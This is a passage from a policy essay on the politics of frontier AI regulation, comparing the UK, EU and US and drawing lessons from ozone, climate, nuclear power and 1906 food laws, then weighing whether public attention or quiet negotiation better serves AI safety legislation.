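The government has a large majority in the House of Commons, so it could probably have passed a bill on frontier AI if it had made one a priority. Its AI plan focused more on encouraging businesses and public services to use the technology than on regulating it. Voters who want regulation rarely choose a party because of it, so ministers have little reason to change these priorities.

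### Differences besides public attention

The EU and Britain reached opposite results on frontier AI rules, although AI seems to have been a minor election issue in both. Low voter attention alone therefore cannot explain either result. Comparing them with the United States is even harder because the political systems differ in other ways.

Party discipline differs between the British, American and European legislatures. A British government with a majority can normally rely on its members' votes, whereas an American president may need votes from the other party to get a bill through the Senate. Members of the European Parliament answer to their national parties as well as to their parliamentary group. Only 7 of the 73 French members who took part voted for the Omnibus, while 65 of 73 had voted for the original act. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that most French liberals and Socialists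 abstained on the Omnibus, even though their groups supported it.

British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament, whereas American companies can ask a court to block a state AI law, as xAI did in Colorado. The AI Act applies directly in all 27 EU countries, so the EU had largely settled on a single rulebook before the Omnibus, while Congress was still arguing over whether to pre-empt state AI laws.

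Most leading frontier developers are American, while many of the European companies that asked for a delay to the AI Act, such as Siemens and Philips, mainly build AI into other products. Regulating frontier developers therefore does less harm to European economies than regulating manufacturers. This may explain why the Act's rules for general-purpose models survived while manufacturers won more time and an exemption for machinery.

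## Ozone, climate change and nuclear power

Most disputes over AI policy are too recent for anyone to know how they will end, but some older disputes about technology have run for decades. In the late twentieth century, American politicians dealt with damage to the ozone layer without a party fight, but they later split along party lines over climate change. Nuclear power is a different kind of case, because much of the public's fear of it was imprecise, and governments acted on that fear in ways that had very different results.

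### Two treaties and two unanimous votes

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production. The US Senate approved the treaty on 14 March 1988 by 83 votes to 0, and President Reagan, a Republican, signed the ratification about three weeks later.

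Later that year, the United Nations agencies that organised scientific assessments of the ozone layer founded a similar body for climate change. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that the two problems had much else in common. Both involved gases that stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, rich countries had emitted most of them, and no country could solve either problem alone. Many Americans could not tell the two problems apart.

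The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for rich countries. In July 1997, months before negotiators finished the treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate agreement that exempted developing countries from limits or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton, a Democrat, never asked the Senate to ratify Kyoto. When President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, he cited the Senate vote as proof of a consensus against it.

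The Senate was therefore united on both treaties, in favour of Montreal and against the terms that became Kyoto. The parties split over climate change later.

### When the climate gap opened

Gallup's surveys show roughly when voters divided over climate change. The figures below come from two Gallup reports, *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (2018) and *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which reports the 2026 poll.

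| Year | Effects of warming have begun: Democrats | Republicans | Humans are the main cause: Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | – | – |
| 2001 | – | – | 72% | 52% |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | – | – |
| 2018 | 82% | 34% | 89% | 35% |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 90% | 28% |

In 1997 Democratic and Republican supporters were one percentage point apart on whether global warming had begun. By 2008 they were 35 points apart, mainly because the share of Democrats who thought it had begun had risen by 30 points. The Republican share had fallen by six. Republicans changed more on whether the news exaggerated global warming, with the proportion who thought it did rising from 34 to 59 per cent over the same period. Since 2008 Republicans have also moved further than Democrats on whether warming has begun.

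Voters now disagree just as strongly about policy. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans wanted more federal action. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the ten years Pew has asked the question.

In June 2026, the parties differed by only seven points in their concern about AI. The climate series suggests that a small gap can widen over time, though it does not show that the gap on AI will.

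### Why the parties split over climate change

Sunstein explains the American decisions on the Montreal and Kyoto protocols mainly by their costs and benefits. Officials expected the benefits of protecting the ozone layer to be so much larger than the costs that the United States would have gained even by acting alone. For Kyoto, influential estimates put the cost to Americans well above the benefit to them. Sunstein adds that American companies led the development of substitutes for CFCs but strongly opposed limits on greenhouse gases. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits by 1986, so senators could vote for Montreal without defying the industry.

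Cost, substitutes and industry support explain well why the United States joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone but stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate. They explain the party split less well, because senators of both parties worried about the cost of a climate treaty in 1997.

The breadth of climate policy may be more important here. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, argued that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone loss. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) described climate policy as affecting "virtually every aspect of economic activity". Limits on CFCs mostly affected a few manufacturers, while limits on carbon affect drivers, farmers, miners and power companies, and revive old party disputes about taxes and the size of government. Jacobson and colleagues identified the same kind of trigger for party disputes in early state AI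 laws.

But breadth cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain faced the same problem and for many years its main parties did not split over it. Orszag and Dinan note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was slower than the United States to accept limits on ozone-depleting gases but keener on limits on greenhouse gases. In 2008 only a few British MPs voted against a law setting a binding target for cutting emissions.

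American party leaders probably account for some of the difference. Gallup (2008) concluded that sceptical Republican politicians and other prominent conservatives had led their party's voters to doubt global warming. That fits the growing Republican belief that the news was exaggerated, but it cannot explain why Democrats became so much more convinced. Democrats may have responded to stronger scientific evidence, or to Democratic leaders such as former vice president Al Gore, whose film about global warming appeared in 2006. Gore's prominence may also have made Republicans more sceptical.

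Members of Congress seem more likely than presidential candidates to have started the division over climate change. Barack Obama and John McCain held nearly identical positions on the issue in 2008, according to The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax?* (2016), although their voters were already far apart. *Data shows increasing political polarization on climate change* (2016), a summary of research by Riley Dunlap, Aaron McCright and Jerrod Yarosh, describes a party gap in congressional support for environmental bills that grew over several decades. Voters could have taken their cues from those disputes long before the presidential nominees disagreed.

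The most plausible account combines these explanations. Cheap substitutes and a cooperative industry gave politicians little reason to fight over ozone. Climate policy threatened many more interests, so politicians could gain support by opposing it, which gave their voters a party position to follow. The surveys cannot show how much each factor contributed.

### Climate laws passed by one party

In 2009 the US House passed a bill to limit greenhouse gases by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. The Senate never voted on it. An observer in 2010 might have concluded that polarisation had made a federal climate law impossible.

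In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act without a single Republican vote. It offered about $370 billion for clean energy and related programmes, mostly through tax credits. The Senate split 50–50, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. A simple majority was enough because Democrats had written the act as a budget bill.

Much of the act lasted less than three years. In July 2025 Republicans used a budget bill, from which senators had just removed a moratorium on state AI laws, to end the tax credits for electric cars and set short deadlines for new wind and solar projects. They kept longer-lasting credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries, which had more support in their party. They could not unbuild the factories that companies had already finished or take back the money the government had already paid out.

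Insurance Journal reports that the second Trump administration also quickly reversed other federal climate policies from Biden's and earlier presidencies. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* mentions the administration's attempt to withdraw the "endangerment finding", the legal basis for regulating carbon emissions as pollution.

Similarly, Australia's Labor government introduced a carbon price in 2012 with support from the Greens and independents. The conservative coalition that had opposed it won the next election and abolished it in 2014. By contrast, a carbon cap that Democrats passed in Washington State in 2021 has survived. Democrats kept control of the state, and in 2024 about 62 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to repeal the cap.

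A party can use budget reconciliation to pass a major law alone, but the law is likely to last only while the party stays in power or the other side finds parts of it worth keeping. Tax credits fit easily into a budget bill, but the Byrd Rule would probably exclude a duty to test frontier models, because the duty's effect on the budget would be incidental.

### Three Mile Island and later closures

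On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling. For several days officials feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, although there was too little oxygen for that to happen. About 140,000 people left the area. The accident released little radiation, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of nearby residents.

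The public's worst fears were wrong, but the main reforms did not depend on them. A commission appointed by President Carter blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and complacent attitudes. Regulators then required better training, clearer instruments and emergency plans, and the power companies set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. American reactors also became more reliable, producing nearly 90 per cent of their maximum output in 2000, up from less than 60 per cent in 1980. These figures measure reliability rather than safety, and other changes in the industry contributed to the rise, but they give no sign that the new rules made reactors unworkable.

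The alarm gave investigators political support, and they found faults that engineers and managers could correct. The reforms also made reactors more expensive to build. They were one reason companies stopped ordering reactors, but orders had begun to fall before the accident.

Later American closures are harder to attribute to fear. Many reactors closed because cheap gas had made them unprofitable. Morris (2019), in *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously*, counted five states that were paying subsidies to keep reactors open, which would hardly have been necessary if public fear had been the main threat. New York's Indian Point plant, however, shut in 2021 after Governor Andrew Cuomo had campaigned for years against a reactor so close to New York City, and gas-fired plants replaced much of its output.

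Closing a nuclear reactor can cause deaths from air pollution if a fossil fuel plant replaces it. S&P Global's *Total US nuclear shutdown would increase air pollution mortality* (2023) simulates the closure of every US reactor and estimates 5,200 additional deaths a year from air pollution. No government has proposed closing them all at once, so the estimate indicates the size of the danger rather than the effect of any actual policy.

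### Germany's nuclear phase-out

An earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Around 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power in the following days and weeks. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the lives of the country's reactors, but by May it had decided to close all 17 by 2022. Eight of them never restarted. The last reactors shut in April 2023.

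Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what this decision cost. To separate the effect of the closures from simultaneous changes in fuel prices, demand and renewable power, they trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017. The model predicted how much electricity each power plant would have produced in each hour with and without the closures. The researchers then calculated how much additional fuel the plants had burned, how much pollution this caused and how many people the pollution was likely to kill.

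They found that the closures reduced nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38 per cent. Hard coal plants supplied an extra 28.5 terawatt-hours. Imports, gas and lignite (a soft, very dirty coal) replaced most of the rest. The extra pollution killed an estimated 1,100 people a year.

They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion was the value they placed on the lives lost. Climate damage accounted for $1.8 billion and higher operating costs for $1.6 billion. They estimated the benefit from a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste at $0.2 billion a year.

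The total depends heavily on how much value the researchers assign to each life, and somewhat less on their other assumptions.

| Estimate | Net cost per year |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, 2020 | $12.2 billion |
| Closures also led Germany to build more renewable power (30 terawatt-hours a year by 2017) | $10.4 billion |
| Accident and waste risks valued at ten times the main estimate | about $10.4 billion |
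| Each life valued at $3 million instead of $7.9 million | $6.4 billion |
| Published version, 2022 | €3–8 billion |

The last row matters most, because the 2020 version was a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) reduced the estimate considerably. Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that the team had extended the data to 2019. Most of the cost still came from deaths caused by air pollution. The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the working paper, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

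Even at the lower estimate, the closures are hard to justify by the risk of an accident. In 2020 Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the closures would break even only if they removed a one-in-three chance, over 21 years, of a disaster as costly as Fukushima. At the bottom of the published range, the required chance would be about one in ten. Estimates for reactors worldwide, scaled to Germany's share of them, imply a chance of about 1 per cent or less.

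### Objections to the German study

In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said the study answered an obvious question because everyone already knew coal did more harm than nuclear power. He thought the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. Jarvis replied that the German debate had focused on prices and carbon emissions and paid little attention to air pollution. Delucchi is right that the study cannot settle whether to build new reactors. But in 2011 Germany had to decide what to do with its existing reactors, and the number of deaths from coal was highly relevant to that decision.

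Morris made a more serious argument before the study appeared, which was that Germany would probably not have built so much renewable power if it had kept its reactors. Germany's annual wind and solar output grew by 91.8 terawatt-hours between 2010 and 2018, while its nuclear output fell by 64.6 terawatt-hours. France kept most of its reactors and added only 27.4 terawatt-hours of wind and solar.

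If Morris is right that the closures caused most of this growth, Germany might have burned as much coal with its reactors as without them. The evidence is against such a large effect. In 2010, when it still planned to extend the reactors' lives, the German government wanted renewables to supply at least 30 per cent of electricity by 2020. It raised the target to 35 per cent after Fukushima. Jarvis and colleagues based their renewables estimate on that increase and still found the closures very costly.

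The anti-nuclear movement may still have helped renewables in a way that a model of power plants cannot measure. Deschenes describes opposition to nuclear power as a founding principle of Germany's Green party, which helped introduce large subsidies for wind and solar power in 2000. Those subsidies probably made solar panels cheaper worldwide, but they began 11 years before Fukushima, so they do not justify closing working reactors in 2011.

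The estimate's climate cost may also be too high. European power companies need permits to emit carbon, and the EU limits the number of permits, so some of Germany's extra emissions may have forced reductions elsewhere. Removing the climate cost would lower the main estimate by only $1.8 billion. The EU's carbon limit does not prevent deaths from soot and other local pollution.

Campaigners have published much larger totals. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2025), by the pro-nuclear group WePlanet, attributes about 24,000 early deaths to the policy. An earlier edition assumed that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost electricity, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found that imports and gas covered a substantial share. WePlanet's total comes to roughly 1,600 deaths a year over some 15 years, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear.

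The phase-out achieved its stated aim of ending the risk of a German reactor accident, but as a way to protect people's lives it was probably a mistake. Yet 81 per cent of Germans supported it in a 2015 survey. Voters can easily connect a nuclear disaster with a particular reactor, while nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to one power station.

### The American food laws of 1906

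Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published as a book in February 1906, described the lives of immigrant workers in Chicago's meat industry. Sinclair wanted to win readers over to socialism, but the filth in their food shocked them instead. Investigators sent by President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed that conditions were disgusting, but they did not confirm the novel's story that workers had fallen into vats and been sold as lard.

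On 30 June Roosevelt signed a law requiring federal inspection of meat and another banning mislabelled or adulterated food and drugs. The novel was only one of the causes. Reformers had campaigned for a food law for years, and the Senate had passed a version in February. Large meat companies could also accept inspection because it reassured foreign buyers and the government paid for it.

The campaign won useful protection for consumers but failed in Sinclair's aim of helping workers. They gained almost nothing, because neither law dealt with their wages, hours or injuries.

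### When poor arguments led to good law

Both the food laws and the reforms after Three Mile Island followed investigations that discarded some of the frightening claims and confirmed others. Officials then wrote rules for the problems that remained. The public did not need to understand the hazard precisely, as long as the people drafting the rules did. Similarly, voters who confused ozone depletion with climate change did no harm to the ozone treaty, which scientists and manufacturers had helped to shape.

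In Germany, the government adopted the protesters' demand and decided within months to abandon nuclear power altogether. Replacing it harmed people who had no obvious way of knowing they were affected. The decision was also harder to correct than a training rule, which an agency can revise after a year, because a company that has begun dismantling a reactor cannot easily restart it.

A remedy's side effects therefore seem to matter more than the accuracy of the fear behind it. Exaggerated fear of contaminated meat led to inspections that would have been worthwhile anyway, whereas the fear of reactor accidents, also exaggerated, led to more coal smoke. For AI, this favours responses that would still be useful if the public's worst fears proved wrong, such as incident reports, over responses that shift the risk elsewhere.

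These cases don't show how often poor argument leads to good law, because they are not a representative sample. People remember *The Jungle* because Congress acted soon after it appeared, but they have mostly forgotten the novels and pamphlets that alarmed readers and changed nothing, and the scares that faded before anyone wrote a bill. The Montreal Protocol is equally unrepresentative because it is among the most successful environmental treaties, and Germany's nuclear phase-out attracted economists partly because it was so large and sudden. A fairer test would take all the technological dangers that worried the public in, say, 1975 and trace what happened with each, including those that led to no law.

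## Whether public attention helps or harms AI policy

People who want AI rules are divided over whether to raise public alarm. Some want a mass campaign, and others would rather negotiate with legislators and companies while few voters are watching. The two groups often want similar rules, so they disagree mainly about what Congress does once the public takes an interest.

### Leicht's case for keeping quiet

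In *Seductive Salience*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues against seeking public attention for AI policy. He claims that once some aspect of AI becomes a major political issue, policy on it depends more on the national mood than on the merits of the proposals. Suppose unemployment rises because of high interest rates. If voters already expect AI to take jobs, many will blame AI, and Congress may restrict it in response. When the economy recovers, support for the restrictions may vanish, even if AI has become more dangerous.

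Leicht expects such mistakes because AI's effects are hard to see. Its benefits, such as faster drug research, are spread thinly through the economy, while local job losses make the news. The dangers that worry him most, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, may give little warning. Politicians therefore explain AI through the causes they already campaign on. Sanders fits AI into his case against corporations, and Hawley fits it into his case against large technology companies. The success of their proposals then depends on whether voters accept the connection and how strongly they feel about the original grievance.

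Leicht thinks some policies need public attention. Large payments to workers who lose their jobs, for example, could hardly pass without public pressure. Attention also helps people block policies, and he cites the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws. But he thinks frontier safety rules and international treaties may need to be so precise that a roughly right version could be worse than none. A poorly designed limit on releasing models, for instance, might lead companies to use their most powerful systems only internally, where the public would know less about them.

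On those subjects, he wants companies and safety advocates to use their political money to keep AI out of campaigns while they negotiate. Where public attention is coming anyway, he recommends preparing for it. For example, advocates could persuade politicians who are likely to campaign on job losses that higher corporate taxes would work better than a tax on the text AI models process. He also warns companies that if they refuse every compromise, advocates will have good reason to stir up the public, and the resulting law may be much harsher.

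In an earlier essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht doubts that anyone could steer a mass movement. Experts change their minds about which rules are useful as the technology changes, but supporters who joined for a simple demand may see a new demand as a betrayal. If a movement had formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, its demand would soon have become unworkable. People who mainly dislike technology companies might also join the movement and take it over.

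Leicht also fears that organised protest would look fake. Legislators treat a wave of phone calls as a sign of what many other voters think, and they may discount the calls if they learn that a wealthy donor paid for the campaign. He prefers small groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as the youth organisation Encode.

The Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill fits his description of imprecise policy, but quiet negotiation may not have produced anything better. By December 2026, Congress had passed no binding law on frontier safety through either approach.

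### The case for campaigning

One argument for seeking public attention is that companies can outlast quiet negotiations. Key (2025), in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, describes advocates turning from expert lobbying to public activism. The experts had won commitments from governments and laboratories, but a change of government or a well-funded lobbying campaign could undo them. A company that profits from the absence of rules can also prolong the negotiations. Leicht calls this a rational reason to seek attention, but answers that the companies would gain only a few months of freedom before facing a worse law. His answer assumes that the public will turn against the companies later whether or not anyone organises it.

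Other advocates doubt that AI laws need support from both parties. A party that adopts an issue brings money, staff and sympathetic officials, whereas a proposal that both parties mildly favour may never reach a vote. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act of 2010, a major health-insurance law, without any Republican votes, and it survived attempts to repeal it in 2017, when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency.

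That law is a favourable example for this argument. Democrats passed its main bill while they briefly had 60 senators, and they will not have 60 in 2027. The law also gave millions of people insurance that they would have noticed losing. Few voters would notice if Congress repealed a requirement to test frontier models, so a partisan AI law might be as vulnerable as the clean-energy tax credits that Republicans cut in 2025.

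Some critics object to Leicht's advice on principle, because they think a small group of experts has no right to decide who hears about a danger to everyone. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* makes a related case for talking to people "as equals" in town halls, unions and churches. Leicht takes the democratic objection seriously, but replies that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result later.

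Leicht's reply works for ordinary laws, but voters can judge a record only if somebody tells them about it, and he wants both sides to spend money keeping frontier safety out of campaigns. The reply is also weak where a mistake could be irreversible, which many safety advocates fear.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that advocates are too timid. It reports that people respond well to blunt warnings, and it criticises the drafters of California's SB 1047 for not being more explicit about extinction. California's experience gives little support to bluntness as a way to pass bills, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed a milder bill. Blunt warnings might still change what voters believe in the longer term.

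Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* offers a different reason to organise the public. It discusses a violent attack that safety advocates condemned but some other opponents of AI celebrated, and suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable because experts had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. One attack is not enough to show this, but if people will be frightened anyway, quiet negotiation gives them no way to act on their fear.

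A broad coalition would be hard to build. Key sees little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and researchers who study advanced AI. One possible model is the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s, which *Go Mobilize* examines for lessons about AI protest. The campaigners won a pause, with the European Union approving no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. Yet most scientific reviews have found that approved GM foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones, which suggests that protest can stop a technology whether or not stopping it is justified.

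### Do radicals help moderates?

Some campaigners hope that extreme groups will make moderate ones look reasonable. Researchers call this outcome a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative if the extremists discredit everyone who shares their cause.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people, that tested both possibilities. Participants read about two activist groups, one after the other. The researchers varied whether the first group had moderate or radical aims, and whether it held peaceful marches or did things like damaging property. The description of the second group, which was moderate, stayed the same.

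In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group was 69 out of 100 after people read about a peaceful group, and 73 after they read about a destructive one. The increase was similarly small in the animal rights experiment. The destructive groups lost support. People in both experiments saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more.

Radical tactics produced this effect, while radical aims made no consistent difference. This weakens the case that demanding a ban on superintelligence will make compulsory audits more popular, because a ban is a radical aim that supporters can pursue peacefully. Legislators comparing bills may react differently from the public comparing activist groups, but the experiments did not test this.

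Moderates may also have to criticise the radicals to benefit from them. *They're going too far* reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, in which the presence of climate radicals increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) found that the benefit varied with the setting. Participants read invented news articles about peaceful, violent or mixed protests. In a British experiment with 485 people, where the protests were about food at a university, the moderates gained from the contrast with the radicals. In an American experiment with 455 people, where the protests were about drilling for gas, the main effect was that the radicals lost support.

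Evidence from a real protest is weaker but supports the same conclusion. The research group Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), the journal article on the survey, reports that people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

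However, they did not become more supportive of climate policy. There were weak signs that the protests made people who already disliked such policies more opposed to them and sympathetic people more supportive. A United Nations climate summit took place at the same time, so the protests may not have caused all of these changes.

Fears that a few extremists will ruin a cause also look exaggerated. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. The researchers concluded that disruptive protests can alienate people from the activists, but found no evidence that they reduce support for the wider cause.

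AI safety groups may find it harder than climate groups to benefit from radicals. Leicht thinks that protesters and policy organisations are likely to share donors, which would help opponents present them as one movement. Simpson and colleagues agree that this could weaken or even reverse the effect. Even if a moderate organisation does gain a few points of support, that is far from enough to pass a law.

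### How attention changes policy

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied why government policy can stay almost the same for years and then change suddenly. They followed nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and other subjects over several decades, counting press articles and congressional hearings and recording whether the coverage was favourable or critical.

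Baumgartner and Jones found that a small circle of officials, experts and companies could control a subject for as long as the public thought well of it or ignored it. Once critics had changed its public image, other committees, courts and state governments took an interest. Each new dispute attracted more attention, and policy could then change quickly. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. In later work on federal spending, they found that most yearly changes were tiny and a few were enormous, with fewer medium-sized changes than a normal distribution would produce.

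This research suggests that quiet lobbying will usually win small adjustments, while public attention can produce a large change whose direction nobody controls. That partly supports Leicht. But Baumgartner and Jones also found that agencies and rules often remain long after the public has lost interest. A campaign may therefore need only one well-written law at the right moment, rather than decades of voter interest. Their theory explains past changes better than it predicts when the next one will come, so campaigners cannot plan around it.

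A burst of attention can also begin with very little evidence. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), build on the finding that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example. Each person who repeats a frightening story makes it easier for others to recall. People with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Activists, journalists or companies can start this process deliberately, and politicians then face demands to act on a risk that may be small.

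One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. A television report alarmed many parents, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for use on food within months. Kuran and Sunstein rely on a few famous scares, which show how public alarm can mislead governments but not how often it does. The Alar example is also disputed, because the Environmental Protection Agency was already moving to ban the chemical over a risk of cancer.

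Kuran and Sunstein wanted experts to review proposed rules and officials to publish better information about how risks compare. Both measures could work alongside a loud campaign about AI, provided that legislators waited for the review before they voted.

### Who gains when nobody is watching

Quiet negotiation can also produce bad law if one side is much better prepared. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. The rules decide who controls large companies, but few voters follow them. Culpepper found that organised managers largely got the rules they wanted because political parties had little reason to get involved.

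For contrast, he examined executive pay, which angers voters, in the chapter *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*. His main finding, stated in the concluding chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that business power falls as public attention rises.

Culpepper thinks managers owe their influence more to skilled lobbying and legislators' deference than to campaign donations. This is a problem for Leicht's argument that AI safety is unlike the fight against the tobacco industry because the advocates of regulation now have plenty of money and good connections in Washington. The advocates may be able to match the companies' donations, but the companies know far more about their own models. A legislator who must decide in private whether a test is practical will probably have to ask the companies that would be subject to it.

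This comparison calls for care because Culpepper studied corporate law in four countries, none of them the United States, and frontier AI has an organised opposition that takeover rules lacked. Still, quiet influence seems to have survived the recent growth of populism. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, concluded that it was "alive and well". *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, an introduction to the same set of articles, adds that people create attention and that no issue is naturally obscure. If so, Leicht is right that political spending could keep frontier safety out of public view, but companies could use the lack of attention too, not only advocates.

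The Foundation for American Innovation argues that, among people who follow AI policy closely, supporters of rapid development and supporters of safety rules watch each other so intently that they overlook whoever benefits from the status quo.

Public attention also helps majorities get what they want. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips used national surveys to estimate public opinion in each American state on 39 policies, including abortion rules, gambling and the death penalty. State law matched majority opinion only about half the time, but it matched more often on issues that attracted more attention.

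Most Americans want more regulation of AI, so this result favours campaigning. But a legislature can turn a yes-or-no opinion on the death penalty into law fairly directly, while it can't work out what an auditor should check from the fact that a majority wants safe AI. Attention may therefore affect whether a law passes much more than what the law contains. Lax and Phillips also found that state policies were more polarised than state voters, so a legislature may respond to the public and still go further than most people want.

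### Parties and the "Secret Congress"

If AI stays in the news, American legislators may find it harder to cooperate. Frances Lee tested one reason for this in *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), a study of Senate votes between 1981 and 2004. Controlling for the subject of the vote, she found that the parties divided more sharply on the president's priorities than on other issues, even when the issue did not usually separate liberals from conservatives. A success for the president helps his party and may hurt the other, so opponents have a reason to vote no whatever they think of the proposal.

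Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias set out their "Secret Congress" theory in the newsletter Slow Boring in 2021. They claim that Congress passes bipartisan laws because the public is not paying attention. A Republican who votes for an obscure bill under a Democratic president gets something to show voters at home, and few people see the vote as a victory for the Democrats. Their examples include a $305 billion transport law, a rewrite of federal schools policy, tougher rules against money laundering and a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics. They advise campaigners to inform congressional staff and help interested members write bills instead of organising a mass movement.

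Other evidence supports part of this theory. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist John Lovett said that media coverage encourages ordinary members to intervene in a bill, which attracts more coverage and makes the bill harder for party leaders to pass. Something similar happened to Klobuchar's AI talks in September 2026, when other members promoted their own plans as soon as the subject was in the news.

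But attention may be a result of conflict as well as a cause. Mary Layton Atkinson, interviewed for the same programme, found that reporters concentrate on bills that the parties are fighting over. A bill on water pipes may be obscure because nobody objects to it, and it might have passed just as easily with front-page coverage. The theory's examples are also mostly successes, and people rarely remember the thousands of obscure bills that die in every Congress.

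Several well-known laws do not fit the theory. Daniel Stid, a writer on American politics, praised the "secret" Congress for laws it passed in 2021 and 2022, including the infrastructure act and the Respect for Marriage Act, but both drew public attention. President Biden campaigned for the infrastructure bill, reporters covered the negotiations for months, and 19 Republican senators voted for it. Melania Trump publicly supported the Take It Down Act of 2025, and it still passed almost unanimously.

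Broader research also gives little reason to think that bills need obscurity to win support from both parties. *Nonparty Government* (Curry and Lee, 2019) examined the votes on every law that Congress passed between 1973 and 2016, and looked separately at the most important ones. Recent laws had nearly as much support from both parties as those of the 1970s, and this was also true of the important laws, many of which the public had heard about. The majority party also failed slightly more often to pass its priorities than in the 1980s and 1990s, even though its members had become more united.

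Curry and Lee found that parties rarely pass laws alone on any subject, so one party is unlikely to regulate frontier AI by itself. Their results do not show that bipartisan law-making is easy, because a study of enacted laws, whether from Congress or the states, leaves out the bills that party conflict killed.

Lack of attention may also help small laws more than large ones. *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, by Howell, Adler and colleagues, found that Congress passed about 30 per cent fewer landmark laws, but a larger number of trivial ones, when control of Congress and the presidency was split than when one party held both. Control will be split from January 2027. More money for the federal body that tests AI models could go into a larger bill with little notice. A power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model would soon attract attention, because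 the company and its critics would both publicise it.

### An invented comparison of the two routes

An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides would have to agree on to settle their dispute. A safety group can take a quiet route, with a 10 per cent chance of producing a precise law worth 10 points, or a loud route, with a 40 per cent chance of producing a law of less certain value. The law from the loud route has probability *q* of being useful, which is worth 6 points. Otherwise it is harmful and scores minus 4. If no law passes, the score is zero.

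The quiet route is worth 0.10 × 10, or 1 point on average. The loud route is worth 0.40 × (6*q* − 4(1 − *q*)), or 4*q* − 1.6. The loud route is four times as likely to produce a law, but the group should choose it only if *q* is greater than 0.65, meaning that about two in three such laws would be useful.

The table changes one assumption at a time. In the rows on repeal, Congress acts before the law has had any effect.

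| Assumption | Quiet route | Loud route | Loud route is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 4*q* − 1.6 | *q* > 0.65 |
| Companies stall, so the quiet route has a 2% chance | 0.2 | 4*q* − 1.6 | *q* > 0.45 |
| Companies want a deal, so the quiet route has a 20% chance | 2 | 4*q* − 1.6 | *q* > 0.90 |
| Congress repeals half of the loud route's bad laws | 1 | 3.2*q* − 0.8 | *q* > 0.56 |
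| Congress repeals all of the loud route's bad laws | 1 | 2.4*q* | *q* > 0.42 |
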